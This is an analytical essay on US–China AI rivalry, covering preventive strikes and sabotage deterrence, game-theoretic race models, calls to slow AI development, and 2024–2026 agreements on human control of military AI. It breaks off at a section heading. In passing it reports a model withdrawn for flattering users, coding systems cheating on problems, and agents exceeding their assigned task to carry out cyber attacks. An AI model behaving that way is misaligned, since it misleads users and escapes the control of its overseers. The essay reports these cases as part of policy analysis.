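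Taiwan may be a more likely place for AI competition to lead to war. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from the island, and they expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. By blockading Taiwan, China could hurt American AI without striking American territory. The more the restrictions keep Taiwanese chips out of China, the less China's own AI industry would lose from a blockade. But the damage to China's other trade could be huge. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than its interest in AI, so it would be hard to say afterwards how much AI contributed to such a war.

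### How quickly AI could change who wins a war

CNAS argues that AGI would make a country stronger only if the country could put it to valuable uses at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. It lists five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: faster economic growth, control of information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and effects on domestic politics. Some of these could weaken the country that got AGI first.

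Armed forces usually take years to turn a new technology into a capability. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American public spending, reported that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost twelve years on average to deliver even an initial capability. AI could speed up design, but people would still have to build factories, test equipment and train crews, which may take a decade.

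Being first may not give a state a lasting advantage. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had learned to use carriers better. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that new ways of fighting spread slowly when they cost a lot and require armed forces to reorganise. A state with weaker AI models might therefore have time to copy the military uses that work.

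Software is the main exception. Cyber weapons don't need factories, and drone units in Ukraine have often changed their software within weeks. An AI system that found flaws in a rival's networks faster than the rival could repair them might give its owner a real advantage within months. If that advantage extended to early-warning systems or nuclear command, it would be much more alarming than an improvement in conventional weapons such as tanks.

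In his RAND essay, Mazarr expects progress toward superintelligence to be gradual and to reach some fields long before others. If so, no single moment would give one country complete dominance, and neither government would see a clear last chance to attack. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also view the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. His argument is weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because progress could then be slow for years and rapid afterwards. He accepts that a single profound threshold would change the situation.

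### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear state

Even a country with much better AI would run enormous risks by attacking a nuclear power that could still retaliate. Fearon, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI won't change this. A first strike would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, and nobody could test the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect important systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. In Fearon's view, even a state with vast economic and conventional superiority could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

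Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it rises to 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of retaliation. In practice the results wouldn't be independent, because a single flaw in a command network could disable many launchers at once, and a decoy that fooled the attacker once might fool it everywhere. This dependence makes a perfect strike more plausible than the multiplication suggests, but it also makes the outcome depend on assumptions the attacker can't check.

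Rendall and colleagues object that we can't say what a superintelligence could do. They compare people speculating about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and add that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This fairly answers the claim that disarming a nuclear state is impossible. But leaders who want to survive would need more than the possibility that a plan would work. They would have to trust an AI's assurance about an untested attack, knowing that a mistake could lead to the destruction of their cities. The objection is more relevant to what the intended victim might believe, because a state can fear an attack without the same proof that it would work.

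Fearon thinks the main dangers come from small groups using AGI to build biological or chemical weapons, and from campaigns to break down trust within societies. If he is right, the United States and China would both be exposed to these dangers, and bombing each other's data centres would do little to reduce them.

### What each side can see

A state that expects its rival to gain power has a reason to attack now only if it might otherwise learn of the rival's progress too late. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the AI policy research institute IAPS, expects China to follow American progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) closely through espionage, and says that American AI projects probably can't keep their technical developments secret. If China can see well into American laboratories, a secret breakthrough is less likely and China can wait. IAPS adds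 that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that the present approach, based on large language models, will lead to superintelligence. They could have good intelligence and still miss the significance of a report because they doubted that approach.

Rendall and colleagues describe current measures of AI's abilities as imprecise and often inaccurate, so two governments could read the same test results and disagree about who was ahead. A state might also enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already broken into its networks, and both could then expect to win.

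People who want money or support can make the problem worse. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a Chinese "moonshot" programme in which players had to judge whether China's timetable was technically believable, as well as claims by an American company that wanted government help. Such a company has an obvious reason to say that its rival is dangerously close to winning and that a subsidy would let it win instead.

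Even a fairly good warning system would raise many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is about to make a decisive breakthrough, and that analysts would sound the alarm in 80 percent of real cases but also in 10 percent of harmless ones. The alarm would then be right only about 30 percent of the time. Halving the false alarm rate to 5 percent would raise that to about 46 percent, which is still a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power. In a crisis, officials would also look for other evidence, and would probably disagree about what it meant.

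### How much time an attack would buy

Suppose a state gets half of a prize worth 1 each year. It expects its rival to reach AGI next year, and its own share to fall to 0.3 from then on. As before, it values each year's prize at 0.9 times the previous year's. An attack that delays the fall by one year saves it 0.2 next year, which is worth 0.18 today. The table shows how many years an attack must delay the fall to be worthwhile, both in this case and if the state's share would fall to 0.

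| Cost of the attack | Years needed if the share would fall to 0.3 | Years needed if it would fall to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, such as deniable sabotage | 1 | 1 |
| 1, such as a limited strike | 8 | 3 |
| 3, such as a strike that may start a wider war | no delay is long enough | 11 |

Cheap sabotage looks worthwhile even for a short delay, but an open strike has to set the rival back for years to be worthwhile. It is unlikely to do so if the rival is building quickly. If the rival's computing power doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the rival back one year, and destroying seven-eighths sets it back three. If computing power doubles every six months, destroying seven-eighths causes a delay of only a year and a half. These figures assume that computing power grows at the same rate after the strike as before. The delay would be longer if the strike also destroyed chip factories,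 which are much harder to replace than data centres, and shorter if the rival had spare chips in storage.

The attacker would also have to destroy what the rival had already learned. Developers can copy a trained model and run it elsewhere. After an attack, they would still know how they trained it, and their government would probably give them more money and better protection.

Missiles can disable data centres. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that this knocked some American military capabilities offline. But these were a few commercial sites across the Gulf from Iran. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear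 weapons.

A state might put its best researchers and computers in one heavily guarded project to keep its secrets from spies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, points out that the centralisation needed for such secrecy would make the programme more vulnerable to a single military attack. It also cites a war game on the race to superintelligence in which states that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Such games show that players can find an attack reasonable, but the players risk nothing themselves, and the rules affect how hopeless the losing side's position looks.

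The table leaves out the possibility that the first country to reach AGI keeps its advantage for good. The order of arrival would then matter more than the number of years, so even a short delay could be valuable. A laggard seven months behind could arrive first by setting the leader back eight months. The leader could retaliate in kind, so this would work only if the leader failed to notice or couldn't respond. The case for attacking therefore depends heavily on whether a first-mover advantage would last, and no one has direct evidence on that yet.

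### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect states to disable any rival project that seems about to give one country control over the rest, or that might escape its developers' control. The attacks could range from secretly degrading a training run to physically destroying equipment. Because each state knows this, they argue, none would openly bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They also recommend clear warnings about how sabotage would escalate, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

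Under MAIM, the motive for preventive attack becomes a reason for restraint, because a state that expects its rival to wreck its project may decide not to start it. Much the same happens in Debs and Monteiro's theory when a weapons programme is fully visible. The danger that an AI might escape control also gives both governments a reason to stop a reckless project, regardless of the balance of power.

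Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, respond that the threat wouldn't be credible. Mazarr later restated their objections. An attacker would have many targets to hit and no reliable intelligence on how close its rival was to superintelligence, and there is no obvious point at which it should act. The threat might even encourage a race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. Each government would watch the other for the critical moment, and misjudging it could start a war.

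The objection that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites is strongest against open military strikes. A state might be able to damage a training run by hacking instead, and Iran did not answer the Stuxnet worm with force. But Iran was much weaker than the countries behind the worm. A small act of sabotage also might not delay an American or Chinese project for long, and repeating it would give the victim more chances to identify the attacker and respond.

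Mazarr thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is also wrong. Peace between the nuclear powers depended on their second-strike capability, which meant neither side could gain by attacking first. MAIM would require both sides to be ready to attack during peacetime. The comparison might still work if fear of sabotage stopped every dangerous project before anyone had to carry it out, but governments would have to agree on which projects were dangerous, which would be hard with ordinary commercial AI advancing every few months.

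Two governments may sabotage each other even when both would rather avoid it. Suppose the outcome is worth 3 to each government if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, the outcome is worth 4 to it and 1 to the victim. Each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 2. If they expect to face the same choice again, each can threaten to answer sabotage with sabotage in every later round. With these numbers, the threat can sustain restraint as long as the chance of another round is at least a half. If they think the race is more likely than not to end in this round, the threat no longer deters sabotage. Restraint could therefore hold for years and break down when one side seemed close to AGI.

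Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses the race through a series of games. Some include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and these dangers could create the conditions for cooperation to keep AGI from spreading. In the small game above, such a danger would help if it made winning alone worth less than leaving each other in peace.

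### Making an attack less attractive

Karl Mueller accepts that even mistaken beliefs about AGI could cause an attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he sorts the ways to prevent one into protecting the programme so that an attack seems likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival something that makes leaving the programme alone more attractive. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent to sabotage when the victim can't prove who did it. Hiding data centres makes them harder to destroy but, unlike hardening their walls or keeping spare equipment, it also takes away one of the rival's ways to check that nothing alarming is going on there. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, that kind of secrecy leads to mistaken attacks.

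*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely, whoever reaches it first. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is based on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and it doesn't call for slowing AI development. If the United States could absorb a Chinese breakthrough without disaster, it would have less reason to attack to prevent one, and the same would be true of China. But some defences against AI-enabled weapons could also protect a country that intended to use such weapons itself, so each side's preparations might worry the other.

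*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not dominate them even if it had AI that made this easy. Rivals might not need to trust it completely. If a rival would lose 1 unit by attacking and 4 units under American domination, it would attack when it put the chance of domination above 25 percent. Lowering its estimate from 30 to 20 percent would be enough to prevent the attack. However, a future president could break the promise, and AGI might increase the gain from doing so. This is a commitment problem again, so the United States would need to give up some of its ability to dominate, or at least make using it damaging to itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* presents restraint as plausible enough to compare with other options, without claiming that it is the best one.

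Mazarr suggests that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also suggests better intelligence, continued investment in AI and stronger protection for society as a whole. He concedes that there is too little trust for the promises to be enough on their own, but they could provide a basis for other steps, and breaking them would at least make an attacker's intentions clearer.

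Official-sounding discussion of attacks can make those promises harder to believe. The CNAS report, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommended that American officials use a simulated crisis to rehearse how and when they would intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Its options included sabotage, cyber attacks and, as a last and most dangerous resort, bombing. TechRadar reported that he had suggested bombing Chinese data centres. In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that such ideas could become American policy because people move between CNAS and the government. Stokes also wanted American agencies to decide what intelligence they would need to justify a strike. That could stop a president from acting on a weak report, but Chinese planners may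 see it as preparation for an attack.

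## Whether a faster race shortens the danger or adds to it

The years before AGI may be dangerous because neither government knows what the other can do. Getting through them faster lowers the total risk only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year. The total risk is then about 18 percent over twenty years and about 5 percent over five. But if hurrying raises the yearly chance to 4 percent, the five fast years are about as dangerous as the twenty slow ones.

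### Kreps's case for speed

Sarah Kreps argues for moving quickly in her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues. She worries that slow, secretive development would produce various "almost-AGIs" that share no standards and fail unpredictably, and that rival governments could misjudge each one. If progress were fast and everyone could follow it, she argues, these governments' expectations would converge, and AGI could help them foresee how a crisis might unfold.

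Kreps doesn't claim that speed alone would do this. She assumes rivals would have moderate transparency, and suggests providing it by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' energy use. She also welcomes the Trump administration's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Governments and companies would have to test their systems and report the results in common ways. Armed forces would need procedures for the rare occasions when an AI gave false information in a crisis. She thinks rivals might take such steps gradually, out of self-interest.

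### How much time there is to save

Hurrying saves the most time when AGI is far away. In 2025, Kreps estimated that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean between 2040 and 2055. Some people in the industry expect it much sooner. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought powerful AI could be two years away and that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". That is close to Brundage's forecast for the end of 2027.

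There are reasons to be cautious about both men's forecasts. Amodei's company sells AI and is preparing to offer shares to the public. Brundage also predicted that AI would probably be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, which was too early. Still, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Academic forecasts used to have much longer timelines. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a survey published in 2022 in which experts on average gave even odds that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060.

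These forecasts also describe different things. Brundage counts only work done on a computer. Kreps's definition doesn't require AGI to be better than people at nearly everything, so AGI in her sense should arrive before Amodei's powerful AI. The gap between their forecasts is therefore even larger than the difference in dates. Two governments could also disagree about whether AGI had arrived, and the ambiguous period would then have no clear end.

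The case for speed is weaker when the forecast wait is already short. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, cutting the wait from twenty years to five lowers the total risk by about 13 percentage points, while cutting it from two years to one lowers the risk by only one point and halves the time left to prepare.

### Brundage's reply

Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because it makes developers careless. Around 2023, he writes, AI companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months so that outsiders could test it, but by 2025 external testing lasted days or weeks. He accepts that companies had become better at testing, but if that explained the whole change, fewer known faults should have reached the public. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and users of several coding systems, including Anthropic's, found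 them cheating on problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if a competitor did.

This is good evidence about companies but weaker about states, because armed forces buy technology slowly and usually want people to stay in control of it. Brundage expects competition to weaken that caution, because each country will find it harder to accept delays that its rival avoids.

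He also thinks a fast race leaves governments too little time to agree on anything. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of developing strategic ideas, diplomacy, talks between the two militaries and confidence-building measures, but the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. One of his fears is a "flash war", which he compares to the sudden stock market crash of 2010. Automated systems on each side would react to one another so quickly that they did serious harm before anyone understood what was happening. A hotline would help little unless governments had prepared in advance, and he saw no public evidence in 2025 that they had done much.

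### The disagreement about transparency

Kreps and Brundage reach different conclusions, but both expect outsiders to be able to see some AI progress. Brundage thinks companies and countries can already make informed estimates of each other's computing power. Kreps assumes that a hard race would leave enough transparency for rivals to understand one another, but Brundage expects competitive pressure to make each side suspicious and keep it from agreeing to the checks that would settle its doubts.

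Brundage also explains why counting computer chips isn't enough. A company may use a data centre in another country, and outsiders can't easily tell what work the chips are doing. Developers can also find algorithms that get more out of the same equipment. The energy use measurements Kreps proposes would also show a project's size more clearly than its purpose.

The early history of the atomic bomb supports Brundage, because competition reduced transparency just as each side's progress began to matter most to the other. American, Soviet and German scientists at first published important results on nuclear fission in open journals. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable.

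Commercial competition partly has the opposite effect. Companies release products and publicise test scores to win customers, so a foreign government can learn a good deal by using the products. It learns less about how the developers made them, and almost nothing about systems they haven't released. Kreps's assumption is therefore fairly sound as long as companies sell their best models soon after building them, but not if those models stay inside companies or governments.

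Part of Brundage's remedy could add to the ambiguity. He wants the leading AI projects to be much better protected against theft, so that reckless groups can't steal a dangerous model. But spying is also one way a rival can reassure itself. Better security would leave the two governments knowing less about each other unless they replaced spying with agreed inspections, which he also recommends.

### What rivals should know about each other

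Several researchers have built mathematical models of technology races that vary how much the participants know about one another. The danger in these models is an accident with the technology, not a war, so they test Brundage's worry about cutting corners more directly than Kreps's worry about miscalculation.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI. With probability s the AI works and the winner gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team that loses to one whose AI works gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

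With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a team that knows only its own skill does best to set its safety at half of that skill. If each team also knows the other's skill, the leader does best to set its safety equal to its lead in skill, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more cautious than that, it could lose to a less skilled team that abandoned safety altogether.

Suppose the leader's skill is 1.4 and the laggard's is 1.1. A leader that doesn't know its rival's skill chooses a safety level of 0.7 and runs a 30 percent risk of disaster. If it knows its lead is only 0.3, it chooses 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk. But if the laggard's skill were 0.2, a leader that knew this could choose complete safety and still stay ahead. In this model, learning a rival's skill makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer.

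The table gives the average chance of disaster across all the skill levels the teams might have, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Race | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

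Lower enmity makes the race safer, and more teams make it more dangerous here. Lowering µ from 2 to 1 makes skill matter less compared with risk-taking. That raises the danger when teams have some information and makes shared knowledge safer than private knowledge. The race is safest when teams don't even know their own skill. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state in 2013, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. That protection has largely gone, since companies now know much better what they gain from more computing power.

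In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a state that leads by L in net performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mL)). Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of winning is 57 percent if m is 1 and 95 percent if m is 10.

If two equally capable states know they are equal, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the best safety level for both is 2/m, capped at 1. They take no risk when m is 2 or less, a 50 percent risk when m is 4, and an 80 percent risk when m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, across the range of possible capabilities, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, private knowledge is safer when m is above about 6.

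They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the American government was spending heavily on the project. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some of its physicists still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The example fits the model, but the fact that the United States was fighting a world war is enough to explain its hurry.

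For the United States and China, the kind of openness Kreps describes would probably reduce accidents if progress depended heavily on luck or if one country was clearly far ahead. It could increase them if both saw that they were only months apart and expected the winner to take everything. The effect of a wide gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In a related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, a wider gap increases the risk between bitter enemies.

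### When both sides would hold back

A country might know how close its rival is to AGI without knowing whether the rival is taking precautions. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when two countries would both choose a careful pace. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less effort on limiting the risks. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

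Accelerating alone is worthwhile when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the product is 2. The table shows what a country can expect if c is 1 and if c is 3.

| Choice | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, neither gains by accelerating alone, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. In that case, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

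Inspections could give it that confidence. They wouldn't be enough when the cost is 1, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by accelerating. The two governments would first have to believe the danger was large, or find a way to punish cheating.

This helps explain why transparency can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Knowing a rival's capabilities can tempt a state to cut corners on safety if the race is close. But a state can more easily take precautions if it knows its rival is taking them too, at least when both fear an accident enough. Kreps's test scores mostly show capability, so they could leave out whether a rival is taking precautions, which is the information that matters most for restraint.

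Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI. Assume the cost is still 1, and that each round without AGI is worth 1 to each country if both hold back and 0.5 if both accelerate. A country that cheats by accelerating alone gets 1.5 for that round, but its rival then accelerates for good. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, holding back is worth 15 in total and cheating is worth 10.6. If the chance is 60 percent, holding back is worth 6.7 and cheating 6.9. Restraint can therefore break down when AGI seems near, as in the earlier sabotage game, but here this can happen even if each side can see everything the other does.

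That supports Brundage, since fast progress makes restraint harder to keep up. But the result assumes that two careful countries earn more along the way than two reckless ones. If faster development brings much better products in the meantime, endless racing is less of a punishment.

Root is less hopeful about repetition. In his first game, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated play makes the competition worse in his games, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that accumulate. Similarly, in the RAND example, a government no longer gains by cheating on a careful rival once the shared cost rises above 2. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments judge the danger the same way, and in 2026 Washington and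 Beijing didn't seem to agree even on whether a proposal to slow down was sincere.

### Whether slowing down would help

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Industry employees made their own appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI agents had gone beyond their assigned task and carried out cyber attacks in the Hugging Face incident. He warned that more powerful agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

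Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees. They would check whether each company followed its own safety practices and report any incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law hindered such agreements. Agreements with authoritarian states would come last. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he recognised it would be difficult to verify whether those states complied.

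Whether a delay would lengthen the ambiguous period depends on what the companies slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk expected research to continue but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would make the ambiguity worse, because Chinese officials would know that the best American systems were more capable than the ones on sale, but not by how much. If companies slowed their research and let evaluators watch, at least some outsiders would know how far the research had got, though Chinese officials might not believe evaluators whom American companies had invited in.

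A delay also has to lower the yearly risk enough to make up for the extra time. In the earlier example, five years at a 4 percent yearly risk carried a total risk of about 18 percent. Two more years at the same rate would raise it to about 25 percent. The delay would make the whole period safer only if it cut the yearly risk to less than about 2.9 percent. Better safeguards against accidents might do that, but they wouldn't necessarily make the two governments less likely to misjudge each other.

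China could also keep going while American companies slowed down. Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States, so he supports restricting its access to chips. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that China is too far behind for this to be a serious worry. But Epoch AI estimates that the gap averages seven months, which is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the two countries could draw level, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is very dangerous when competitors can see each other's progress. Tighter chip restrictions might prevent that, but they would make it even harder to persuade Beijing that a slowdown was for everyone's safety.

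Brundage points out that governments needed years to negotiate past arms control agreements and work out how to verify them. A slowdown of one or two years would probably be too short for a full agreement on AI, but it might be long enough to test some of the verification methods he describes, such as hardware that confirms certain facts about an AI system without revealing the rest. Researchers could also start on these methods without a slowdown, and the preparations that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would be useful even if Washington and Beijing keep refusing one.

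## What rules the United States and China have set for AI

By the end of November 2026, American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that their governments should hold talks on AI, and that they should warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to American officials, the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. None of this was in a treaty, and the two governments had yet to explain how most of it would work.

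### From Lima to Shenzhen

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the promise in their accounts of the meeting. An American official had publicly asked China and Russia for such a commitment that May. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva the same month, but did not hold a second round before Biden left office. The Lima promise required little of either side, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a computer.

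Talks resumed under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi came to Washington in September, and late on the 25th the White House published the American terms in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the terms provided for a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

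Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", though researchers usually keep the term for systems far more capable than people. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. In the Chinese account of the summit, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the incident channel the next day and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

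It is less clear whether the channel exists yet. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Washington and Beijing had agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear.

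Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that the technology "always remains under human control", in a sentence with no mention of armed forces.

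The next day, Bessent gave a more specific account on American television, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

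Trump added that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He still opposed wider rules, rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's position.

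The American and Chinese accounts are compatible. Xi may have agreed in private to what Bessent described but left it out of his public account, perhaps to avoid limiting his own forces. Bessent may also have turned a general remark into a specific promise, since he was presenting it as a major achievement of the trip. Without a text, Chinese commanders and the next American president will have no agreed wording to follow. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

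### What "human control" would rule out

The four public wordings forbid different things. The table applies each one, read literally, to some plausible cases.

| Case | Lima: humans decide on nuclear use | Bessent: humans in "any military decisions" | Bessent: a human involved in launching a "major military operation" | Xi: AI "under human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president orders a nuclear strike that an AI recommended | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
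| A commander starts a large operation in which drones pick their own targets | Not covered | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear |
| A ship's defences fire at incoming missiles without asking anyone | Not covered | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| A company's AI agent breaks into a foreign network against instructions | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Broken |

Bessent's broader version would forbid automated defences that navies have used for decades because people are too slow to stop a missile seconds away. He probably meant the narrower version, but that applies only to the start of an operation, and most of the decisions a military would want to hand to AI come later.

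The two governments also define autonomy differently. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. China proposed a much narrower definition at UN talks in 2018, under which a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started. A drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off is autonomous by the American definition but not the Chinese one, so if both governments promised to ban autonomous weapons as each defines them, only the United States would have to change anything.

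A person can also be involved without deciding much. In March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard, after their system wrongly classified it as an incoming missile. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

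### Which incidents, and who would report them

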